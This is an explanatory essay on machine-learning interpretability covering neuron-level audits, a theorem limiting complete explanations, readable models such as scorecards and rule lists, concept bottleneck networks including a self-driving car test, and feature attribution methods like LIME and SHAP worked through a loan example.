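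Cammarata's figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. The audit counts neuron poles, the positive and negative directions in which a neuron's value can move. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes these figures and Cammarata's claim of similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

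News reports compare the 90% with a figure from 2023, when Cammarata's OpenAI project could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz points out that the two percentages are not comparable. A better comparison uses the same model. With newer AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which is small compared with the rise from 1.7%. But he may also have changed what he counts as an interpretation, which could shift the figure much more.

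Nanda called the work interesting but objected that the essay defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. A loose definition is risky because someone who is free to stretch a label to cover each new example will nearly always find one that fits. A stricter test would be to choose the label first and then check whether it predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs.

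Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that he separates his observations from his proposed explanations and his speculation. He labels as highly speculative the idea that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs.

If he is right, engineers will need to spend less effort disentangling neurons before studying them, but they will still face the other obstacles. An output may depend on thousands of neurons with small effects, so labelling each one clearly would still leave a long list, like the 200 clear items in the bank's score. Neurons also interact. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that is harmless alone but forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a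 neuron for socks. And in a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the unexplained 2–4% would amount to 40,000 to 80,000 poles, any of which might matter in a particular case.

### A theorem about complete explanations

Better tools might remove any of these obstacles in a given model. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, looked for a limit that no tool could remove. Their proof, which relies on exact definitions, shows that four conditions cannot all hold: the system works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. This result covers explanations of any form, while earlier impossibility results applied to particular methods, such as scoring each input's contribution.

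The complexity condition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it, so its complexity is low. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its complexity is high. The conditional complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the output y given the input x.

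Perplexity measures a system's performance as 1 divided by the probability the system gave to the correct output, so lower values are better. If that probability was 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its base-2 logarithm is 3 bits. The log perplexity, which researchers often call the loss, is 0 if the system was certain of the correct output.

A completely faithful explanation for a given input is a text from which a fixed program can calculate, to any precision, the probability that the system gives to each possible output. An arbitrary name for the system would not be enough, even if it were unique, because nobody could work out the probabilities from it.

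Suzuki and Wang require only that an interpretable explanation be short. A short text may still be incomprehensible, but a text that is too long to read is not interpretable, and showing that one necessary condition fails is enough to prove impossibility. They calculate that a person who read day and night for a year would get through about 4 billion bits of text. A small language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits. Those parameters, with the code to run them, are a completely faithful explanation of the model, but reading them at that rate would take about seven years.

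Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the system gives to output y for input x, and let E be the length of the explanation in bits. The theorem then states:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The first term is the log perplexity. The constant c depends on the programming language and the rules for reading explanations, but not on the system, the input or the output. The same inequality holds for averages over many inputs and outputs. Ignoring the small logarithmic term and the constant, the loss plus the length of the explanation must be at least the complexity of the output.

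The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that prints y. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probability of every possible output and divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, with widths equal to those probabilities. They can then identify y by giving a binary number that falls within its segment. Narrower segments need more digits, and a segment of width Q(y|x) needs about −log₂ Q(y|x). A fixed decoding program that has the explanation can draw the same segments, find the one that contains the number, and print y. The decoder, the explanation and the binary number therefore form a complete program for y, so their combined length must be at least C(y|x), the length of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

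Suppose the correct output is an image with a complexity of 100,000 bits and the explanation is 10,000 bits long, or about 1,400 characters. The logarithmic term is about 27 bits, so if we ignore the constant, the loss must be at least roughly 90,000 bits. The system therefore gave the correct image a probability of at most about 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Reducing the loss to 1,000 bits would require an explanation of about 99,000 bits.

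### How far the theorem reaches

The mathematics does not establish how often real systems meet the theorem's conditions. Nobody can calculate the complexity of real outputs, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this and argue from history instead that if short programs could produce good text, someone would probably have written one before large language models. They present this as a hypothesis that further AI development will test.

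High complexity alone doesn't rule out a short explanation either. If the correct output is a record of 100,000 fair coin tosses, its complexity is about 100,000 bits. But no system can predict the tosses, so the best possible loss is also 100,000 bits, and a system that achieves it can be fully explained in one sentence by saying that it treats every sequence as equally likely. The theorem restricts explanations only when an output is complex and the system still predicts it well. Suzuki and Wang prove that such cases exist, using a single fixed string that has no short program.

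The definition of a completely faithful explanation also differs from what most people mean by "explanation". For one input, the text only has to give the probabilities of the outputs, not how the system arrived at them. With the loan formula, "the bank refuses this applicant with certainty" would qualify. This very short sentence is the same empty answer that Besold and Uckelman criticised.

The theorem gives almost no information about a single yes-or-no decision. One short program prints "yes" and another prints "no", so a one-bit answer never has more than a small constant complexity, however large the model that produced it. The constant c can absorb this complexity, and the inequality then holds for an explanation of any length. More generally, a program can always print an output by quoting it in full, so the theorem never requires an explanation of one output to be much longer than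 the output. For a 300-word chatbot reply, the most it can require is about 300 words.

The result changes if many decisions are treated as a single output. Suppose the input is the files of 100,000 applicants and the output is the correct decisions, a string of 100,000 bits. The proof still works if the explanation is one statement of the rule for everyone, since a program can apply the rule to each file. If the loan formula gives every correct decision, the whole string has a short program, so the theorem allows a short explanation. But if the shortest program that gets all the decisions right is 20,000 bits long, a system that makes every decision correctly and with certainty needs an explanation of nearly 20,000 bits. Randomness in who repays would raise the loss and the complexity by about the same amount, so it would not shorten the explanation much.

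The theorem can therefore restrict an auditor's complete account of a lending policy, but not an explanation of why one applicant was refused. An account of 20,000 bits is only about 500 words, which the auditor can read in two minutes. The theorem becomes a practical obstacle when the account needs millions or billions of bits.

Suzuki and Wang also note that the network's output could include its internal values. The output for a single loan decision would then be long, and a complete account of it might have to be long too. But an applicant who asks why the bank refused the loan is not asking for every number the network computed.

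Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This is reasonable advice for systems that generate text or images, where outputs are long and probably complex. For lending or parole decisions, it needs other support, such as the many interactions in the 80-input network. The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave it to future work to measure the faithfulness of incomplete ones and find their limits. Their inequality does not determine whether a description that is correct in 99% of cases could be far shorter than a complete one or hardly shorter at all.

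### Whether an explanation has to be complete

Zerilli had already argued that nobody should demand complete explanations as a general rule. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as a wish to protect local parks and a belief that the ban was necessary to do so. A scan of the members' brains during the vote would contain far more information but make those considerations harder to find. Human brains are also too complex for anyone to trace a decision through them, and Zerilli sees no reason to set a higher standard for a machine that does an official's job, unless something about the machine calls for it.

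Zerilli thinks an explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it meets two conditions. It must describe the decision in terms of beliefs and goals, as people do when they explain each other's decisions, which keeps it brief. It must also let someone predict the system's outputs for new cases much better than chance. Zerilli does not claim that machines literally have beliefs. In a parole system, the "beliefs" would be the facts about the prisoner and generalisations from training, such as that people over a certain age who have committed a serious offence are high-risk.

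An explanation should predict outcomes so that it can be checked. If the factors it names really produced the outcome, the same factors should produce the same outcome again. It should also be brief, because a perfect simulation of the system would predict everything without helping the applicant understand the decision. Even a very incomplete explanation can be enough to challenge a decision. A prisoner who learns that the system associates Hispanic heritage with criminality has grounds for a legal complaint without seeing the rest of the model.

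This is a good answer to anyone who takes the theorem to show that explanation is hopeless, but it is less convincing about how easily one can find a short explanation that tracks a system. Zerilli's evidence is a risk tool that takes 137 variables and is used by American law enforcement agencies. He says that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found they could predict the tool's output from the offender's age and number of previous convictions. In fact, they showed that a classifier with those two variables predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. Equally accurate models can still disagree about individuals. If two classifiers each classify 65% of defendants correctly, they could disagree on as many as 70%. The two-variable rule might therefore be a poor explanation of what the tool did in a given case.

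A short rule that matches a model in most cases may also fail the people who most need an explanation. If the rule agrees with a bank's model for 95% of 100,000 applicants, it misstates the model's decision for the other 5,000, some of whom may be people the model treats unfairly. Zerilli accepts that some situations call for deeper explanations, but he regards them as exceptions. He also assumes that models trained to classify cases are too simple to deceive anyone about their reasons. He does not make this assumption about chatbots that write their own explanations.

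The loan formula shows how much an explanation can safely leave out. "The bank approves applicants who have sufficient income and no missed payments" omits the address, all four weights and the threshold, so nobody could calculate a score from it. But it still predicts every decision correctly, and the refused applicant can learn from it that fixing only one of the two problems will not be enough.

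## Models designed to be readable

The rule "approve anyone with sufficient income and no missed payments" gives the same decisions as the loan formula, so the bank could use the rule instead. An applicant who asked for an explanation would then get the rule itself, and nobody would have to check whether a summary matched it. Some researchers build learned models on this principle, letting a training program choose the numbers or conditions, but only within a form that a person can read.

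### Scorecards, trees, rule lists and curves

A scorecard gives points for a few facts about a case and converts the total into a risk. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one that a program called RiskSLIM learned from data. This scorecard estimates the chance that police will arrest a released prisoner within three years.

| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
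|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

Totals of −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points mean risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. Anyone can work out that the same person at 30 would have 1 point and a risk of 50%. Even in this model, the effect of one fact on the risk depends on the others, because going from 1 point to 2 adds about 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 adds only about 7.

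A decision tree is a branching series of questions. A tree for the loan might first check whether the applicant has sufficient income and refuse anyone who does not. It would then check the others for missed payments, refuse those who have any, and approve the rest. Applicants can follow the path that applied to them. A rule list is similar, but its if-then rules come in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides it.

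Generalised additive models, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the 1980s, suit inputs that vary by degree, such as income in dollars. Training fits one curve to each input. To score an applicant, the program finds the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds up the heights. If the income curve climbs until $40,000 and is flat after that, an increase in income from $50,000 to $60,000 will not change any applicant's score, whatever their other inputs are.

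In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model of this kind, trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could safely go home would have sent away people who needed that treatment. Because asthma had its own term in the sum, doctors could find the problem and remove the term.

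### What a sum of curves leaves out

A purely additive model cannot reproduce the loan formula. It would have to take the form

score = a + f(A) + g(B) + h(C)

where a is a constant and f, g and h can be any functions. Changing A from 0 to 1 then adds f(1) − f(0), and neither B nor C appears in that difference. So sufficient income must be worth the same to every applicant. In the loan formula it is worth 0.2 to someone with missed payments and 0.6 to someone without them, and no choice of f can equal both.

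If all eight combinations of inputs count equally, the additive formula with the smallest squared error is

score = −0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.1C

Every score from this formula is wrong by 0.1. The refused applicant gets 0 instead of 0.1, and the approved one gets 0.8 instead of 0.9. With the threshold at 0.5, all eight decisions are still right, so the bank could switch to this formula without changing any outcome. But the explanation of income's effect would change. Sufficient income would now add 0.4 to any applicant's score, twice as much as it originally would have for the refused applicant.

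To keep the interaction, developers replace the separate terms for A and B with a table that covers both. For two yes-or-no inputs, the table has four entries: 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. If income and missed payments had ten levels each, two separate curves would contain 20 values, while a joint table would contain 100. The reader would also have to look up both facts at once, since income would no longer have its own curve. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so developers usually add only the few pairs that improve accuracy most and show each as a coloured grid, as Caruana's team did with the pneumonia model.

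### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, institutions should use models like these instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

Her first premise is that post-hoc explanations must be wrong. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so an imitation worth having alongside it must differ from it somewhere. If the imitation is right in 90% of cases, a reader cannot tell whether their own case is among the other 10%.

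This premise holds for an imitation meant to cover every case. But an explanation can also be incomplete without being false. "Your missed payments lowered your score" may be entirely true of a black box, even though a bank could not score applicants from that sentence alone. The premise is therefore too strong for partial statements about one decision. Someone still has to establish that such a statement is true, and with a readable model they could do so by inspecting the model itself.

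Rudin adds that an imitation can match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, the 137-variable commercial risk tool that Zerilli discussed, which American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race is correlated with both of these in the data. If COMPAS uses them in a non-linear way, a linear imitation may give weight to race even if COMPAS does not use it. ProPublica also found that black defendants who were not rearrested had received high-risk scores more often than white defendants who were not rearrested. Rudin's objection does not affect this finding, because a tool's errors can be counted without knowing how it works.

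The second premise is that on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or debt, complex models are often not significantly more accurate than simple ones. Rudin notes that a well-known graph from the American defence research agency DARPA, which shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, was not based on data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The large improvements in accuracy came from being able to see what a model was doing, which let her team notice and correct errors in the records.

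Complexity also causes practical problems. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the 130 entries for COMPAS have a 73% chance of including at least one error, compared with 3% for a rule with three inputs. Judges must also combine the score with facts it omits, such as how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS leaves this out.

She therefore suggests prohibiting black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker alternative would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She thinks the hardest obstacle to overcome is commercial, because a company cannot easily charge for each use of a rule that fits on an index card.

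### COMPAS against three rules

Rudin supports the second premise with a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether police will arrest someone within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
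4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, but CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of them at once. For the Broward County data it found the best list in under a minute.

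On that data, COMPAS and the three rules made both kinds of correct prediction and both kinds of error at similar rates. This is good evidence that the courts gained no accuracy from a secret questionnaire with more than 130 items. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is not one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin believes people could interpret it if its owner published it. For learned models she relies on other comparisons, in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

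The simple and complex models are equally accurate here, but neither is very accurate. Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS made correct predictions for roughly 65% of defendants. Whether police will arrest someone depends on much that isn't in court files, so a more complex model has little extra to learn. Rudin and several colleagues later argued in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023) that noisy outcomes are one reason simple models do so well in areas such as criminal justice and lending.

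Readable rules are also easier to criticise. The first rule predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with three. A defence lawyer can challenge that in court without hiring an expert, but still needs a legal argument against using sex or age.

### Newer evidence on accuracy

Studies since Rudin's paper have given her second premise qualified support. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 sets of tabular data. They tuned all the models thoroughly, using 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Comparisons like this answer an old complaint that researchers compared carefully tuned black boxes with outdated simple models.

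But black boxes have also improved. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Noah Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a neural network that they trained on millions of artificial tables. It can make predictions on a new table without further training. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed the best earlier methods by a wide margin. A readable model that matches the methods of 2018 may therefore be less accurate than the best black box available now.

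Both studies report results across many datasets, so a particular bank cannot use them to work out how much accuracy it would lose. The bank has to run the comparison on its own records, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require, and then decide how much any difference matters. Even a gap of one percentage point means 10,000 more wrong decisions over a million applications.

### Many models, many accounts

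Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, which is one reason to expect that some model will be both accurate and readable. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. He considered a researcher with 30 variables who wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations typically have errors within 1% of the lowest. The variables that appear to matter can differ from one of these equations to the next.

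Rudin uses the effect to support her position, arguing that a large set of models nearly as accurate as the best one will often include a model that people can read. Breiman himself drew almost the opposite conclusion. He thought that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict in prediction and that researchers should put accuracy first. Results on tabular data favour Rudin more often than Breiman's view would suggest, but the size of the set varies by problem, and it may not contain a readable model.

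The same effect weakens any claim to have found *the* reason for an outcome. Consider two trees for the loan. The first checks income, then checks for missed payments only if income is sufficient. The second checks for missed payments, then checks income only if there are none. Both trees are easy to follow, and they give the same decision for every possible applicant. But an applicant who fails both tests (A = 0 and B = 0) is refused after one question in either tree, for insufficient income in the first and for missed payments in the second.

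Whichever tree the bank runs, the path through it faithfully explains what the program did, but not what makes people default. The path can also be poor advice, because it shows only one of the two problems the applicant has to fix. The bank could avoid this by publishing the whole tree, which is easy when the tree has two questions but less useful when it has fifty.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio du Pin Calmon and Berk Ustun used ProPublica's COMPAS data to measure how often models with nearly equal accuracy disagree about individuals. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people. For 44%, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was used. A complete explanation of why one of these defendants was classified as high-risk would include the developers' choice of one model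 over others that were almost as accurate.

Aaron Fisher, Rudin and Francesca Dominici have proposed reporting the range of a variable's importance across all accurate models instead of its importance in one. If every accurate model relies heavily on prior offences, an analyst can say that predicting well on this data requires using prior offences. If some accurate models do not use a variable, the analyst can say only that the chosen model happens to use it.

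### Where readable forms run out

The usual objection to Rudin is that much of machine learning does not use tabular data. A scorecard can add a point for a prior arrest because someone has already recorded the arrest as a fact. The inputs from a photograph are pixels, which mean nothing individually. The meaning of a word in a text depends on the words around it. Nobody has produced a scorecard that can translate a letter or answer a question about one.

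Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages with images, but thinks researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into the network. One of her examples, a network she developed with Chaofan Chen and others, classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of stored training pictures. A person can see which parts the network matched, such as one bird's head with another's. However, the network computes their similarity from internal numbers that nobody can interpret. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that pictures can score as similar for reasons people would not recognise, such as marks left by image compression.

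Even on tabular data, a model in a readable form, such as the bank's 200-item scorecard, can become too long to read. A tree that asks ten questions on every path can have 1,024 endings. An applicant can still check the ten answers that applied to them, so the tree explains individual decisions well, but an auditor would struggle to understand the policy as a whole. Models become this long partly because older training programs add conditions one at a time without looking for the best combination. Rudin says these programs may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Newer programs such as CORELS are designed to find the shorter set.

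Sometimes a model is long because of the form it is written in. For example, one sentence can state the rule that approves an applicant if an odd number of 80 binary inputs equal 1, but a decision tree for that rule would need 2⁸⁰ endings, because changing any single input reverses the result.

### Named concepts in the middle of a network

A compromise for images is to use a neural network to identify named concepts in the image and a simpler second part to make the decision from those concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) called this design a concept bottleneck model. In one test, the first part of their system estimated features that radiologists look for in knee X-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part predicted how severe the arthritis was from those estimates alone, and was about as accurate as an ordinary network.

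A doctor who sees that the system has missed a bone spur can correct the number for bone spurs and let the second part recalculate the grade. An ordinary network has no such number to correct. However, people must know in advance which concepts matter and label the training images with every one. The first part also remains a black box, so the doctor can't see how the system detected a bone spur, only that it did.

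Concept scores can also carry information that their names do not convey, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a lender's network passes every file through two concepts, "steady income" and "reliable payer", each scored between 0 and 1. Training rewards the network for getting both the concepts and the final decision right, so it might learn to score people with a steady income 0.94 on that concept in most postcodes but 0.91 in postcodes with many defaults. A loan officer would read both scores as "yes", but the part of the network that turns scores into decisions can treat 0.91 as a reason to refuse the loan. The applicant's postcode then affects the decision even though neither concept mentions it.

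Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) trained a network to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only its scores for two concepts: whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For any other digit, the correct value of both concepts is "no", which doesn't indicate whether the digit is odd. The network still did much better than chance on these digits, so the exact scores must have contained additional information about the image.

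Rounding each score to 0 or 1 closes most of this channel but often lowers accuracy, since the listed concepts rarely cover everything that helps with a prediction. Developers can add concepts to recover the lost accuracy, but a longer list is harder to read.

### The Concept-Wrapper Network

In September 2026, *Nature* published a test of a concept layer in a real self-driving car. Eoin Kenny and colleagues, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, applied their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) to a planner, the neural network that determines where the car goes next. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, such a planner takes in data from cameras and from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It condenses the data into an internal summary of the surroundings and produces a trajectory for the car to follow.

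The researchers inserted CW-Net after the summary to convert the planner's internal numbers into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". In the main version, the final stage uses these scores to rate the possible trajectories, and a display shows the same scores while the car is moving. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions, so that adding it would not make the car drive worse.

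*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed from that of leading planners by less than 1%. Tomov, who works at Motional and helped to lead the research, calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage acts only on the concepts. This is an advantage over a system that writes a plausible sentence afterwards. But the claim is about the planner with CW-Net inside it, and two planners that drive equally well can still choose differently at a particular junction. Leakage is also a concern, because if the final stage receives graded scores, as concept layers often provide, it could respond to small differences that mean nothing to the person reading the display.

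#### The cone and the cyclist

The team tested the car on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. CW-Net's display instead showed a stopped vehicle as the cause, although no vehicle was there. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

Removing the cone, which did not require CW-Net, ruled out the obvious explanation but did not reveal the true cause. For that, the researchers relied on the concept scores, and Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data. The display therefore accurately reported the planner's mistake, but it did not show which part of the scene had triggered it. Engineers would need further tests to find that out.

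In another test, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, so the driver thought the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car each time.

Accounts of the fault differ slightly. MIT News attributes it to a model that was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception system detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to use that information. Tomov also says the car detected the cyclist properly. On either account, someone who watched only the car's movements would have seen a series of safe stops and might have trusted the planner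 more after each one.

The planner's flaws made these tests easier to pass. The team deliberately used an earlier, experimental version that Tomov says had "notable gaps", so the display had large mistakes to reveal. A driver might notice much less with a planner whose faults were fewer and subtler.

#### The online studies

The researchers also tested larger groups online. The Rundown reports that one study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, on awareness of the driving situation, analysed 99 participants after excluding those who failed attention checks. In the second study, participants predicted the car's behaviour better with CW-Net's concepts than with information about speed and steering, including during surprising events.

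The comparison with speed and steering matters because almost any extra information might improve people's guesses. Some of the recordings came from public roads in Las Vegas with a person driving, so they show real traffic but not what happens when the planner controls the car there. Participants also watched on a screen, with nothing at stake. No one has yet shown that CW-Net reduces crashes.

Tests found errors in the concept classifier's scores, so a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" might reflect a real vehicle, a planner's mistake like the one near the cone, or a faulty label. According to The Rundown's summary of the project's website, CW-Net is a proof of concept that the team tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner. Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, which they may not have if they must take over before the car reaches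 a cyclist.

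## Scoring the inputs with LIME, SHAP and saliency maps

Many models that banks and hospitals already use have neither a readable form nor a layer of named concepts. Engineers often explain these models' outputs with feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in one output. They don't have to change the model, and for some methods they only need to be able to enter inputs and see the outputs. For the refused loan applicant, the scores might be −0.4 for income, −0.4 for missed payments and 0 for address.

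This looks like a scorecard, but it is a post-hoc explanation, and the meaning of the numbers depends on the procedure that computed them.

### LIME: a straight line near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It relies on the fact that a complicated function often looks nearly straight over a short distance. To explain one output, the program takes these steps:

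1. It describes the case as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words in an email or patches of a photograph.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting random words or turning random patches grey.
3. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
4. It weights each copy by its nearness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is a width that someone has to choose.
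5. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, allowing it only a fixed number of parts, such as ten. The slopes of this linear model are the explanation.

With the loan formula, the program can flip an answer instead of deleting a word. If it flips only income and missed payments for the refused applicant, there are four cases. Each flip multiplies a case's weight by w, a number between 0 and 1.

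| Sufficient income (A) | No missed payments (B) | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | w |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | w |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | w² |

Sufficient income adds 0.2 + 0.4B to the score, and the weighted share of cases with B = 1 is w/(1 + w). The best-fitting line therefore has this slope for income:

0.2 + 0.4w/(1 + w)

If D is the ordinary straight-line distance, w is exp(−1/σ²). A width of 0.5 makes w about 0.02 and the slope 0.21. The slope is 0.31 at a width of 1 and 0.39 at a width of 3. As the neighbourhood widens, the slope approaches 0.4, income's weight in the best additive formula. Changing the width from 0.5 to 3 therefore nearly doubles the apparent importance of income, even though the applicant and the loan formula stay the same.

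If the program fits the line to the bank's decision instead of the score, the slope becomes w/(1 + w), which is only 0.02 for a width of 0.5. Income seems to hardly matter, because changing it alone would not get this applicant a loan, even though nobody can get a loan without it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear model may fit badly if the original model is strongly nonlinear even near the case being explained. The chosen parts of the input can also be unsuitable. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches one by one will not reveal that it responds to the overall tint. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the linear model fits and showing users the result. In one test, they trained classifiers to use at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for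 LIME on simple text classifiers, but it doesn't show how to choose the width of the neighbourhood for a more complicated model.

### SHAP: an average over every order

The interaction between income and missed payments also makes it hard to divide a score among the inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides the score using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members.

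In its simplest form, SHAP starts from a comparison case and changes its inputs one at a time to match the case being explained. It measures how far each change moves the score, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the results for each input.

The approved applicant is the comparison. If income changes first, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so income accounts for −0.6. Changing the payment record then lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.1, so the payment record accounts for −0.2. In the opposite order, the payment record accounts for −0.6 and income for −0.2. Income and payment record therefore average −0.4 each. The two applicants have the same answer for address, so its share is 0, and the three shares add up to the difference of −0.8.

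For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison's. The second bracket is the effect of changing input i after those in S. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, it is always one half.

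Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting score plus all the shares equals the model's output.
- Missingness: an input that counts as missing from the case has a share of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

LIME can violate the first of these. With the widest neighbourhood, its line gives the refused applicant a score of 0, although the formula gives 0.1.

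Exact SHAP values take a lot of computing, because 30 inputs can be combined into more than a billion sets. Lundberg and Lee therefore found weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values, which programs can estimate from a sample of the sets. LIME's own weights do not generally produce Shapley values.

### The comparison behind the number

The proof applies only after someone has defined what counts as a missing input. In the loan example, this requires choosing a comparison. The table shows how three comparisons affect the explanation for the same refused applicant.

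| Comparison | Its score | Share of income | Share of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved applicant (A = 1, B = 1, C = 1) | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Someone with sufficient income and missed payments (A = 1, B = 0, C = 1) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| The average of a pool of applicants | 0.52 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In the second row, missed payments score zero because both people have them. The third row assumes that half the pool has sufficient income, that 80% have no missed payments, that income and missed payments are unrelated, and that everyone has a long-standing address. Missed payments now look like the main reason for the refusal, although the formula treats A and B identically. They rank first only because they are less common in this pool than low income.

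Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by an average of this kind, which requires a further choice when inputs are correlated. Suppose the bank also records whether applicants own a car. The formula doesn't use car ownership, but everyone in the pool with sufficient income owns a car, and no one else does. For simplicity, assume everyone in the pool has missed payments and a long-standing address, and half have sufficient income. The average score is 0.2, and an applicant with neither sufficient income nor a car scores 0.1.

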